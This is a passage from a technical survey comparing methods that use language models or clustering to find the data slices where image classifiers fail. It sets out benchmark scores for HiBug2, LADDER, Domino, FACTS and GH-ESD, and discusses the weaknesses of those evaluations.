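For errors that come from the data, HiBug2 gives GPT two images of the same class and the attributes found so far, and prompts it to propose new attributes that capture the differences. The pairs come from the dataset and need not include a misclassified image. For difficult cases, HiBug2 prompts GPT to suggest what could make one class look like another. Each attribute has to describe the main object, the background or the whole image. The attributes in the pose list range from "is standing on one leg" to "is background similar in color to main object" and "noise level".

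GPT first writes the possible tags without looking at the data, which helps keep them at one level of detail. It then checks a sample of validation images for tags it missed. A "not visible" tag covers images where the relevant part is missing. Finally, GPT tags each image for all the attributes in a single query.

### Searching the combinations

Some failures need more than one tag to describe. The ResNet18 that Chen and colleagues tested tended to mistake teddy bears for polar bears when they were white and not holding anything. HiBug2 therefore searches combinations, and there are a great many of them. With $n$ attributes, at most $m$ tags for each, and up to $k$ attributes at a time, the number of candidate slices is at most

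$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\binom{n}{i}m^{i}$$

CelebA has labels for 40 yes-or-no attributes. If the classifier predicts one of them, 39 are left to describe its failures. Combining up to three of these gives the following numbers of candidates.

| Attributes combined | Choices of attributes | Tag combinations for each | Candidate slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 2 | 78 |
| 2 | 741 | 4 | 2,964 |
| 3 | 9,139 | 8 | 73,112 |
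| Total | | | 76,154 |

A brute-force search compares every candidate combination of attributes with every image. For 10,000 images and combinations of up to three attributes, that is about 760 million comparisons. Allowing a fourth attribute would add 1,316,016 candidates.

HiBug2 shortens its search by counting images. It starts with single tags, drops any that cover fewer than ten images, and never looks at a combination that contains a dropped tag. This works because adding a tag can never increase the number of images. Suppose only eight people in the 39-attribute example wear hats. Dropping "hat: yes" also removes 76 pairs and 2,812 triples, so one check eliminates 2,889 candidates. HiBug2 cannot use accuracy in the same way, because adding a tag can raise or lower it. A classifier might do well on white bears and on sitting bears but badly on white bears that are sitting.

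HiBug2 then builds larger combinations, one attribute at a time, from the smaller ones it kept. To make a triple, it takes two of the remaining pairs that share a tag, such as "white and sitting" and "white and indoors", and finds the images that belong to both. A triple can contain ten images only if each of its pairs does, so this shortcut doesn't miss any triples of the required size. For combinations of four attributes, it made the search about 510 times faster than brute force.

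The last step uses the classifier's results. HiBug2 removes any slice on which the classifier does better than on the broader slice it came from, and ranks the rest by accuracy. If "white and sitting" has 50% accuracy and "white, sitting and indoors" has 55%, HiBug2 removes the narrower slice, because the extra tag does not help locate the errors. Everything before this step depends only on the images, so HiBug2 can reuse the enumeration for another classifier.

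In the 39-attribute example, each image belongs to 9,919 of the 76,154 candidates, so one weakness can appear under many descriptions. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the ResNet18 on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.875 on matching images and from 0.840 to 0.862 on slices that shared one of the two tags, but fell from 0.829 to 0.791 on slices that shared neither. They conclude that slices with different tags do not necessarily reflect different bugs.

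*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) also searches combinations of tags, but it gets the tags from an image-tagging model called Recognize Anything, not from a language model.

### Proposals from text drawn from the data

Ghosh and colleagues object that HiBug asks for attributes without any text from the data and so gets superficial keywords. The averages that LADDER subtracts to choose its sentences come from the classifier's own features, $\Phi(x)$. A learned projection $\pi$ carries these into the joint space of images and text, so the difference for each class is

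$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{right}}\,\pi(\Phi(x))-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{wrong}}\,\pi(\Phi(x))$$

LADDER retrieves the sentences whose embeddings have the largest dot product with Δ. It starts from the classifier's features, whereas Domino starts from CLIP embeddings of the images, so LADDER's sentences should be closer to what the classifier responds to.

A two-dimensional example shows why the subtraction helps. Let the first number measure water and the second birds. Suppose the correctly classified waterbirds average (0.8, 0.9) and the misclassified ones average (0.2, 0.9). The difference is (0.6, 0), so the bird dimension cancels out. A sentence about a duck on the ocean, with embedding (0.9, 0.4), scores 0.54, while one about a bird on a branch, with embedding (0.1, 0.5), scores 0.06.

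For each attribute it suggests, GPT-4o also writes several test sentences describing it in different settings. LADDER compares images with the average embedding of these sentences and puts those that score below a threshold into a candidate slice, so the slice contains images that lack the attribute. For example, accuracy was 97.3% on flying waterbirds and 68.6% on the rest. A user who learns that the classifier fails on waterbirds without an ocean still has to find out what those images show instead.

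LADDER calculates only one difference per class. If a class has two unrelated failures, both contribute to the average of the misclassified images, much as separate failures can merge in one Domino cluster. Retrieving 200 sentences may let the language model separate them, but the sentences may not cover both.

*LLM as Dataset Analyst* (Luo, An and colleagues, 2024) describes SSD-LLM, a method that uses the classifier's errors only at the end. First, a multimodal model writes a detailed caption for each image. GPT-4 then reads random batches of captions and suggests dimensions along which they differ, such as action or location. It reads more batches to list attributes within each dimension, such as water or grass for location. This avoids a problem that Luo and colleagues see in MetaShift, which lists "surfboard", "water" and "grass" side by side as contexts for dogs, although one photograph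 can show all three.

To refine the list of attributes, SSD-LLM has GPT-4 classify the same caption several times. If the answers differ, GPT-4 merges attributes that overlap or adds one that is missing. It then assigns each caption to one attribute in every dimension. SSD-LLM calculates the classifier's error rate for each group only after this step, and GPT-4 summarises the worst groups.

Luo and colleagues tested these steps by comparing the groups with human labels on photographs of people doing everyday things. Refinement raised the accuracy of grouping by action from 75.6% to 81.7%. Without refinement, suggesting dimensions in five rounds instead of ten lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 65.2%. The language model can therefore omit a useful dimension if it reads too little text.

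In GH-ESD, Zhang and colleagues give a language model a short task description and ask why a vision model might fail. Some answers, such as "bicycle at night", are specific enough to test directly. Others name a broad attribute, such as the colours of cats. For each broad attribute, a vision-language model captions image regions, focusing on that attribute. A language model then extracts the values from the captions, merges synonyms and rewrites each value as a phrase to test.

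GH-ESD scores each region from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a hypothesis, so it can check whether errors become more common as the fit improves. Among regions that score above 0.5, it fits a line to the errors in each of a series of score windows and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. For example, if the error rate rises from 20% at a score of 0.6 to 40% at 0.9, the slope is about 0.67 and the hypothesis passes. Because the test uses the steepest slope from many windows, a chance pattern has several opportunities to pass. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank-correlation test, which performed about as well and held up when they corrected for the number of hypotheses.

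| Method | What the proposing model gets first | Language-model proposal in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|
| HiBug | A question about the task | Yes |
| LaVMD | A question about the task | Yes |
| HiBug2 | Questions about the task, and pairs of images | In part |
| LADDER | Sentences selected using right and wrong predictions | No |
| SSD-LLM | Captions sampled from the dataset | No |
| GH-ESD | A task description, and captions of image regions | In part |
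| PRIME | The images themselves, through a tagging model | No |

HiBug counts as strict because ChatGPT chooses the attribute names before BLIP looks for their values. HiBug2 and GH-ESD each mix the two kinds of proposal in one list, so one cannot tell from their overall scores what general knowledge alone would have found.

### Whether seeing the data helps

Two experiments compare sources of attributes while keeping the rest of the method fixed, and their results differ. Jiang and colleagues ran LaVMD on NICO++ with candidate attributes from three sources. With 200 candidates, words from captions of the images reached a Precision@10 of 0.67, words from Llama 2 reached 0.56 and frequent words from Wikipedia reached 0.45. Captions also scored highest with 50, 100 and 400 candidates. Wikipedia's words did better than Llama 2's with 50 and 100 candidates, although Jiang and colleagues call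 Llama 2's words more stable and better. Averaged over the four list sizes, Llama 2's words scored about 0.52 and Wikipedia's about 0.50.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for object detection. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, those from region captions reached 0.21, and the two together reached 0.73. The patterns from the two sources overlapped by 14%, so the captions helped despite their low score.

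The choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. The failures in NICO++ come from contexts such as rock, grass and water, which captions tend to mention. For the detection benchmark, three computer-vision researchers studied the detectors' errors and wrote the slice definitions. Their categories included objects that are hard to see or easily confused, the kinds of difficulty a language model would list if asked. The language models also differed, since Jiang and colleagues used a small version of Llama 2 and Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Neither experiment settles whether a current model would still need captions to find the failures in NICO++.

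### The case for naming first

The main argument for these methods is that every slice comes with a definition people can read. PRIME found that a classifier that was 86.23% accurate on apes was only 41.88% accurate when the ape was black, hanging and near a branch. Anyone can check whether a new picture fits this description and collect more that do. PRIME also requires that dropping any one of the three tags leaves a group on which the classifier is more accurate.

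Images in the same cluster don't necessarily share attributes. Rezaei and colleagues compared the distances between images of faces and birds with the attributes people had labelled in them. Images that shared many attributes could be far apart, and nearby images could have little in common. In the HiBug paper, Chen and colleagues also point to meaningless automatic descriptions, such as "a photo of setup by banana".

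A written definition also lets researchers check a slice on new data. In the HiBug paper, Chen and colleagues took slices with validation accuracy at least 20 points below the model's overall accuracy and found matching images outside the training and validation sets. Accuracy on these images was still below average, by about 24 points for retail products and about 10 for lipstick and for a ten-class ImageNet task. The failures were partly real, but at least half the apparent drop disappeared on the lipstick and ImageNet tasks, as one would expect when a search picks the worst of many small groups.

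A slice's definition is only as reliable as its tags. Chen and colleagues argue in the HiBug2 paper that a few wrong tags rarely change a slice's average accuracy. That is reasonable for large slices, but in a slice of ten images, one wrong tag can change accuracy by up to ten percentage points. The wrong tags may also not be random, since a dark or blurred image could mislead both the classifier and the tagger.

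Zhang and colleagues argue that tags are also too crude to describe some failures, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" together don't specify what is hiding the bicycle. HiBug2 could in principle use a yes-or-no attribute such as "is hidden by a person", so the limit lies more in the attributes it tends to generate than in tagging itself. Still, full sentences make such relations easier to express. In a synthetic test of LADDER, the language model inferred from captions that a classifier relied on a yellow box being to the left of a red one.

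### Attributes that nobody names

In the HiBug paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a failure if its attribute is not on the list. They say that ChatGPT may neglect some kinds of attributes, especially for uncommon tasks. They therefore provide an interface for adding and editing attributes, but this only helps users who already have some idea what to look for.

HiBug2 lengthens the list of attributes and removes the useless ones later. Chen and colleagues defend this with the attribute "is man-made object presented", which looks irrelevant to telling bears apart, but BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when something like a zoo fence was in the picture. Comparing images side by side should also help find unexpected attributes. With text, comparing an English product review with a Spanish one would immediately suggest language as an attribute, and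 Spotlight found a failure related to language by searching for high loss.

HiBug2 can also predict failures in tag combinations that are missing from the validation images. It either takes a known error slice and replaces one tag with the most similar tag for the same attribute, or asks GPT which combinations would confuse the classifier. Average accuracy on the predicted slices was below the model's overall accuracy. Both methods extend the search to new combinations but add no attributes, because the replacement tags come from the existing list and GPT is prompted not to invent new ones.

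Mixed methods draw attributes from the data, but like Bias-to-Text, they depend on what the captions mention. Ghosh and colleagues list this dependence first among LADDER's limitations. They found that for everyday photographs, descriptions written by a multimodal model worked about as well as the retrieved captions. For chest X-rays, real radiology reports worked better than generated ones.

Text from other sources can provide information that captions omit. Ghosh and colleagues gave LADDER's language model the records attached to a set of mammograms, including patient age and technical details of the image files. The language model proposed that age and the way the files encode brightness might cause errors. The classifier's accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10 points between the two brightness encodings.

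Zhang and colleagues concede that no automatic method can guarantee a complete list of hypotheses, because the possible failures of a deployed system are open-ended. They recommend involving people more closely, and their tool lets users discuss, select and add hypotheses in a chat window before GH-ESD tests them.

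## Controlled tests where the failures were known in advance

When the true slices are known, experimenters can run a clustering method and an attribute method on the same classifier and score both against those slices. The comparison by Konforti and colleagues is the most useful of these because they were promoting a third approach, CB-SLICE, and so had little stake in which of the two did better. They tested CB-SLICE against Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and HiBug2.

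### Domino against HiBug2 on the same classifiers

Konforti and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on each of four datasets. Each cell below gives Precision@10 and then MGF, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
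| MetaShift | 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.64 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.34 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.14 | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

On Precision@10, Domino is well ahead of HiBug2 on Waterbirds and MetaShift, level with it on CelebA, and behind it on MNIST-Sum by about one standard deviation of Domino's score. On MGF, which is computed over the whole slice, HiBug2 does better on every dataset except MetaShift.

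The same researchers also tested two concept-bottleneck models per dataset, the kind of network that CB-SLICE needs. One learns to predict concepts first and then classes, while the other learns both jointly.

| Dataset and training | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, sequential | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| Waterbirds, joint | 0.62 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.76 |
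| CelebA, sequential | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| CelebA, joint | 0.64 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0.39 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift, sequential | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MetaShift, joint | 0.86 / 0.40 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum, sequential | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| MNIST-Sum, joint | 0.41 / 0.02 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.95 |

Across the twelve pairings of dataset and network, Domino had the higher Precision@10 in nine and HiBug2 had the higher MGF in nine. When Konforti and colleagues switched the image network on Waterbirds to DenseNet-121, Domino again led on Precision@10 and HiBug2 on MGF for all three types of classifier. Domino would therefore usually work better for someone who plans to look at ten pictures per slice, and HiBug2 for someone who plans to use whole slices, such as for retraining. Neither did well on Waterbirds,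 where an average of three-quarters of the images in a matched HiBug2 slice were outside the known failure group.

The tie on CelebA is weak evidence because the ordinary classifier barely failed on the listed groups. The concept-bottleneck models did fail on those groups, with accuracies between 68% and 77%, and Domino led on Precision@10 for these models by 0.08 and 0.24.

GEORGE, which clusters the classifier's own features, performed inconsistently. It scored 0.83 and 0.84 on MetaShift's concept-bottleneck models, about the same as CB-SLICE on the sequential model, but only 0.22 and 0.18 on the Waterbirds models. Spotlight never scored above 0.25. Konforti and colleagues suggest this is because high loss alone does not separate one kind of failure from another. The settings may also have hurt Spotlight, since it returned only two or three regions per classifier, and in tests by Plumb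 and colleagues it had found 79% of the failures planted in generated shapes.

The five runs probably understate the uncertainty. HiBug2's scores do not vary between them, so the runs seem to have repeated the search on one trained classifier. Networks that start from different random weights can make different mistakes, and the runs would not capture that variation.

### What correct labels left to test

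HiBug2 performed only the last of an attribute method's usual steps here, searching labelled images for high error. Konforti and colleagues gave it the datasets' own concept labels, such as 112 labels for bird parts and four for backgrounds on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, CLIP had assigned most of the labels. No language model proposed attributes, so the scores are evidence about enumeration and ranking but not about the quality of a language model's proposals.

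HiBug2 normally searches one class at a time, but here it searched all classes together because, according to Konforti and colleagues, slices within one class would be too small for Precision@10 to mean much. It considered combinations of up to three labels and kept those with accuracy below the dataset average.

Searching the classes together makes the task much harder. In the resampled Waterbirds set, 155 of the 930 birds on water are landbirds, so a slice of all birds on water is 17% landbirds. Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the birds on land. Since "landbird" is a class and not one of the labels, HiBug2 has to approximate it from bill shapes and wing colours before it can isolate landbirds on water.

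If HiBug2 had searched the landbirds alone, the label "lake" or "ocean" would have selected only landbirds on water. These slices would also be large enough. With two water backgrounds, at least 78 of the 155 landbirds on water must share one, and at least 22 of the 44 waterbirds on land must share a land background. Any ten images from these slices would be correct, so HiBug2 should score close to 1.0 on both measures. The per-class test would therefore be trivial, and the joint test mostly measures how well a few labels can stand in for a class, so HiBug2's 0.25 on Waterbirds is weak evidence against checking attributes one by one.

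On MNIST-Sum, even a joint search can define each planted group exactly with at most three labels. One group is "2 on the left" with "2 on the right", and the other is "1 on the left" with "1 on the right" and "not red". Both groups have 25 images and very low accuracy, so a complete search should keep both and score 1.0. HiBug2 scored 0.55, the score it would get if it isolated one group perfectly and matched the other at 0.1. The published settings do not explain this shortfall, and the score should not be taken as the limit of what enumeration can do with perfect labels.

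Domino was also at a disadvantage because Konforti and colleagues chose its number of slices with the Silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are and ignores the classifier's errors. This gave Domino 4 slices on Waterbirds, where its inventors normally fit 25 clusters. With 3,696 images, the 4 slices averaged 924 images each. Even if a slice of that size contained every landbird on water, they would make up only 17% of it, and every waterbird on land would make up only 5%. Domino's MGF of 0.05 is partly a result of using so few slices, and more slices might have changed the ranking on MGF.

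### LADDER against Domino and FACTS

Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER, which used GPT-4o to propose hypotheses about where a classifier fails, with Domino and FACTS. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, the NIH chest X-rays and two collections of mammograms, RSNA-Mammo and VinDr-Mammo. The classifier was a ResNet50 for photographs and X-rays and an EfficientNet-B5 for mammograms. In the mammograms, the known shortcut is calcification, calcium deposits that often accompany cancer, so a classifier may miss cancers without them.

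LADDER had the highest Precision@10 on all six datasets, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the gain on medical images as 50%. This is probably a relative gain, because the paper's percentages are relative wherever it also gives the underlying numbers. In its repair results, for example, it reports a rise from 68.1 to 82.5 as 21.1%. A relative gain of 50% could mean six correct images in the top ten instead of four.

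On chest X-rays, LADDER found that the classifier missed most collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube. It correctly identified 31% of these patients, compared with about 98% of those with a tube. LADDER found much the same attributes when Ghosh and colleagues varied the classifier's architecture and pretraining data.

The result on photographs is less certain because Domino's score depends so much on who runs it. Zhang and colleagues quote LADDER's published scores as 0.86 on Waterbirds and 0.85 on CelebA. If LADDER came first in its own paper with those scores, Domino and FACTS must both have scored below 0.86 on Waterbirds there. Both scored 1.0 in the FACTS paper, which would put them ahead of LADDER.

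Zhang and colleagues also ran LADDER on NICO++, where it had no published scores. It scored 0.32, 0.52 and 0.54 on the three versions, from the weakest correlation to the strongest. Domino scored lower, at 0.24 to 0.27, and FACTS scored higher, at 0.56 to 0.62. The conditions favoured FACTS because the classifiers were trained with its own recipe, which strengthens the shortcut. Even so, LADDER's lead over FACTS does not extend to NICO++, the only dataset here where another team both ran LADDER and trained the classifiers.

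### Repairing the classifier with each method's slices

Precision@10 scores a method on only its top ten images. A more practical test is to use the slices to repair the classifier, then measure its accuracy on the group where it does worst. Ghosh and colleagues did this with slices from LADDER, Domino and FACTS, using the same repair procedure for all three.

The procedure scores how well each image matches a hypothesis such as "the bird is near water". It converts the score to a probability and labels the image as having the attribute if the probability exceeds 0.5. It then builds a set of held-out images, balanced between those with and without the attribute, and retrains only the classifier's last layer on that set. Every hypothesis gets its own retrained layer. For a new image, the procedure uses the layer whose hypothesis fits the image best.

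LADDER's slices gave the highest worst-group accuracy on photographs, chest X-rays and mammograms. Repairing the classifiers with these slices raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 82.5% on VinDr-Mammo. However, the repair procedure requires a written hypothesis that can be matched to any image. LADDER produces such hypotheses and clustering does not, so part of LADDER's advantage may come from the procedure being designed around its output.

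Another comparison in the paper suggests that the repair procedure itself affects the results. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) also retrains the last layer on balanced data, but it uses the true group labels, whereas LADDER has to find the groups itself. DFR still did worse than LADDER, reaching only 88.2% on Waterbirds and 68.1% on VinDr-Mammo. Besides identifying the known group, LADDER must have benefited from having several retrained layers to choose from or from balancing attributes other than the listed one.

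Zhang and colleagues repeated the repair test on two datasets, with ten runs each. They repaired the classifier using LADDER's own procedure for the slices it found. For Domino, FACTS and their own method, GH-ESD, they scored each image by its highest match to any slice, then retrained a single last layer on the images with the highest and lowest scores.

| Source of the slices | Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy |
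|---|---|---|
| Domino | 89.8% ± 2.2 | 82.7% ± 0.2 |
| FACTS | 88.9% ± 2.8 | 60.0% ± 1.1 |
| LADDER | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 87.8% ± 1.5 |
| GH-ESD | 90.4% ± 1.7 | 88.2% ± 0.4 |

On Waterbirds the four methods perform about equally, and LADDER no longer has an advantage over Domino. On CelebA, LADDER and GH-ESD are about five points ahead of Domino. FACTS did not improve on the unrepaired classifier there, whose worst-group accuracy was 62.2% in the LADDER paper.

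When testing LaVMD, Jiang and colleagues ran a control that helps show how much of a repair depends on slices. They gave the classifier's last layer ordinary further training on the validation images, without slices or group labels. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 40.0% to 81.3%, while LaVMD's repair, which trains the last layer on sentences, raised it to 73.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 35.6% to 85.5% with ordinary training and to 81.6% with sentences.

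The official Waterbirds validation set has as many birds on the unusual background as on the usual one, so simply training on it weakens the shortcut. (Choosing among the saved versions of the model by worst-group accuracy did require group labels.) A repaired Waterbirds classifier is therefore poor evidence that a method found the right slice, unless the comparison includes a run that retrains on the same images without any slices. On NICO++, by contrast, ordinary training lowered accuracy on images that don't fit the shortcut by 1.4 points, while using sentences raised it by 2.6.

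### How much of the medical gain comes from the text

LADDER's largest lead is on medical images, where it had access to radiology text, which clustering methods do not use when they form groups. For chest X-rays, it retrieved sentences from a large archive of real reports. LADDER uses text to define each slice, so better text can directly raise its Precision@10. It cannot raise Domino's, because Domino uses text only to describe slices it has already formed.

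The retrieved sentences sometimes come close to stating the answer. For patients with a collapsed lung, one mentions an enlarged air pocket "but with chest tube" and another describes the placement of two chest drains. These sentences supply the idea of chest tubes, but the language model still has to identify a tube as a likelier shortcut than the size of the collapse, which was also among its hypotheses.

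The mammogram text is narrower still. Ghosh and colleagues used sentences that earlier work had generated from templates, such as "there is calcification in the right breast". The templates cover nine kinds of finding, including masses, breast density, skin thickening and calcification, which was the known shortcut. The retrieval step still had to select calcification using the classifier's right and wrong answers. That is a real achievement, but selecting from a short list is much easier than an open search.

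Swapping the language model made little difference. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B emphasised somewhat different attributes, but all four proposed the ocean for waterbirds and bamboo forests for landbirds. The three models used on the chest X-rays (all but Claude) each proposed chest tubes for collapsed lungs. Worst-group accuracy after repair was nearly identical across language models on Waterbirds and CelebA. GPT-4o and Gemini did better on the medical datasets, so the language model's medical knowledge may help somewhat.

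The source of the captions mattered slightly more, at least for photographs. Here is worst-group accuracy after repair with four captioning models:

| Captioning model | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| BLIP-2 | 91.6% | 89.2% |
| ClipCap | 91.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 90.3% |

The range is 1.7 points on Waterbirds and 2.9 on CelebA. The paper's discussion does not quite match its table. The discussion lists GPT-4o at 94.5% and 91.9% and describes ClipCap as consistently the worst, but ClipCap is second best on Waterbirds in the table. Differences of a point or two are not worth interpreting here.

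For chest X-rays, real reports worked better than generated ones, but LADDER still identified chest tubes when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the X-ray embedding model with any of three others. These experiments suggest that the text and the step that selects sentences from it contribute more to the medical gain than the choice of language model does.

These tests can't show whether a language model is needed. Showing that would require one run in which a simple keyword extractor, like the one in Bias-to-Text, is given the same 200 or 100 retrieved sentences, and another in which the language model proposes attributes without being given any. If the extractor also returned "chest tube", the gain would come from the text and the retrieval.

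### Scores copied from paper to paper

Two more papers compare their methods with clustering methods on these benchmarks. Most of the scores they compare come from other papers, which used different classifiers. The table combines the Precision@10 scores that Zhang and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues list. The NICO++ percentages show the strength of the correlation in the training data.

| Method | Starts from | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ 75% | NICO++ 90% | NICO++ 95% |
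|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure Directions | Errors | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Bias-to-Text | Errors | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Domino | Errors | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | Errors | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS | Errors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| LADDER | Text from the data | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LaVMD | Named attributes | 0.95 | 1.00 | – | – | 0.56 |
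| GH-ESD | Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

Failure Directions trains a linear classifier in embedding space to separate the images a model gets right from those it gets wrong. ViG-FACTS is a later variant of FACTS by another team. Zhang and colleagues list FACTS at 0.90 on CelebA, while Jiang and colleagues list it at 1.00.

The scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are too close to the maximum to rank the better methods, and they look more impressive than they are. Jiang and colleagues point out that ten random images would score 0.5 on their Waterbirds test set, because half the birds in each class are on the unusual background. LaVMD can also submit its 36 most suspicious attributes for each class, and only the best match counts. If each attribute returned ten random images from the class, the best of the 36 would average about 0.82. Real attributes overlap, so they give fewer than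 36 separate chances, but a score of 0.95 is still much closer to chance than it seems.

NICO++ separates the methods better. GH-ESD does best on two of its three versions and ViG-FACTS, a clustering method, does best on the third, with no difference larger than 0.04. LaVMD scores slightly below FACTS, though it was tested on a smaller network. On this evidence, good clustering and language-based methods can do about equally well on planted correlations.

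GH-ESD's ablations help explain its score on NICO++. At the 95% level, Zhang and colleagues tried three language models for writing the hypotheses, and the score ranged only from 0.67 to 0.69. The choice of model for matching images to hypotheses mattered more. SigLIP, an embedding model similar to CLIP, scored 0.51, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o, which process the image and the hypothesis together, scored 0.69 and 0.71. With SigLIP, GH-ESD would have scored below FACTS. Most of its lead comes from a better model for matching images to hypotheses, which clustering methods might also be able to use.

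Language has a more basic advantage when the validation images lack examples of the failure. Jiang and colleagues tested this by removing birds on the unusual background from those images. Domino's Precision@10 on the test set was 1.0 when the share of these birds was 50% or 30%, 0.95 at 10%, and 0.75 when there were none. LaVMD's stayed at 0.95, as expected, because the method does not use those images. Developers could realistically face this problem. If their validation photographs include no waterbirds on land, they can't find that failure by grouping mistakes, but they can find it by asking about forests.

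### Groups recovered, causes untested

All these scores count images, so a method gets full credit for finding a slice of landbirds on water whether or not it explains why the classifier fails on them. Konforti and colleagues describe a case where the obvious explanation, the water, is incomplete. Their concept-bottleneck models correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, so the water alone does not cause the errors. In one slice, the model wrongly predicted that the landbirds were medium-sized. About 94% of birds labeled medium-sized are waterbirds, and those seen on a lake are nearly all waterbirds. The combination of lake and apparent size led the model to the wrong class.

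A slice's name can be plainly wrong without lowering the score. Konforti and colleagues used Bias-to-Text and Domino to describe a slice of women from CelebA that CB-SLICE had found. Bias-to-Text described it as "native" and Domino as "man".

LADDER's names are more sensible, but often narrower than the listed slice. For cats, whose known shortcut is being indoors, the closest hypotheses concerned televisions, windows and beds. For dogs, they concerned leashes, motion and beaches. A person would quickly see what each set has in common, but an automatic check for the word "indoor" would count the cat hypotheses as misses. Precision@10 gives credit whenever the images are right, regardless of the name.

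### Biases the language model may already know

Waterbirds has been public since 2019, and many papers discuss its backgrounds. The link between blond hair and sex in CelebA is just as well known. A language model trained on web text has probably been trained on descriptions of both. If it proposes "background" for a bird classifier, the proposal may come from those descriptions, and its success would not predict how well the model works on a developer's private data. None of the comparisons above includes a run designed to measure the effect of this prior exposure.

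To guard against part of the problem, Ghosh and colleagues left the dataset's name and words such as "water", "gender", "tube" and "background" out of LADDER's prompt. But the retrieved sentences may still identify the benchmark. Several of the landbird sentences place the bird in a bamboo forest, which is one of only four backgrounds in Waterbirds and an unusual place to photograph a cardinal.

The prompts for GH-ESD are much less careful. For Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues tell the language model that the dataset's makers cut birds out of photographs and moved them onto different backgrounds. For NICO++, they list all six contexts (dim lighting, outdoor, grass, rock, autumn and water). Each true slice pairs a class with one of these contexts, so the prompt contains every attribute the method is meant to find. This probably explains why changing the language model hardly affected the score.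 GH-ESD's results on NICO++ are therefore good evidence about how well it matches images to phrases, but very weak evidence about how well it proposes those phrases.

Clustering methods are less exposed to prior knowledge of the failures. Domino, for example, forms its groups before it uses any text. But researchers also know the failures, and can use that knowledge, even unintentionally, when they choose the number of clusters or the weight on errors. Konforti and colleagues resampled their Waterbirds validation set partly for this reason, so that its balanced groups would not leak information about the true slices during model selection.

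The best way to rule out a language model recalling a known failure is to test it on one that nobody has written about. Ghosh and colleagues created such a failure by pasting the yellow and red boxes mentioned earlier onto photographs of birds. The yellow box was on the left in 95% of the training images of one class, and the boxes were in random positions in the other class. LADDER's language model proposed the relative position of the boxes as its first hypothesis. It could not have remembered this from a paper, so language models can at least sometimes infer a new shortcut from text. GPT-4o's captions made this easier because they described the boxes and where they were. The experiment was also only a demonstration, with no scores for Domino or FACTS for comparison.

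MNIST-Sum has the opposite gap. Its planted failures were new and Domino ran on it, but HiBug2 was given its labels instead of proposing them. A fair comparison would combine the two designs by planting a new failure, having a language model propose the attribute from a neutral description of the task, and running a clustering method on the same classifier.

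## Tests on failures that nobody planted

A language model cannot have learned about a failure that nobody has described, and ordinary vision models have many such failures. To score a method on them, someone must first study the vision model's mistakes and list the correct answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for object detectors in *SliceLens*, the first version of the GH-ESD paper. The later version calls the resulting benchmark GESD.

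### A benchmark built from detectors' mistakes

GESD uses more than 12,000 photographs: 5,000 everyday scenes from COCO, 3,769 street scenes from KITTI and 3,347 pictures from a face-detection collection. Zhang and colleagues ran them through four object detectors and a segmentation model, which traces each object's outline. Experts studied the pooled errors and wrote 42 failure hypotheses, half for detection and half for segmentation. Annotators then checked which objects fitted each hypothesis and showed the error it described.

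Some detection hypotheses are about missed objects, such as closed umbrellas, baby faces and people inside cars. Others are about false detections, such as dumpsters mistaken for trucks. The smallest slice contains 12 open suitcases, and the largest contains 2,449 red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs.

| Method | Starts from | Precision@10, detection |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS (adapted) | Errors | 0.28 |
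| HiBug (adapted) | Named attributes | 0.31 |
| HiBug2 | Named attributes | 0.63 |
| GH-ESD | Task knowledge and region captions | 0.73 |

HiBug2 comes second, 0.10 behind GH-ESD. The first version of the paper reported a lead of 0.42 over HiBug, but most of that lead came from leaving HiBug2 out of the comparison.

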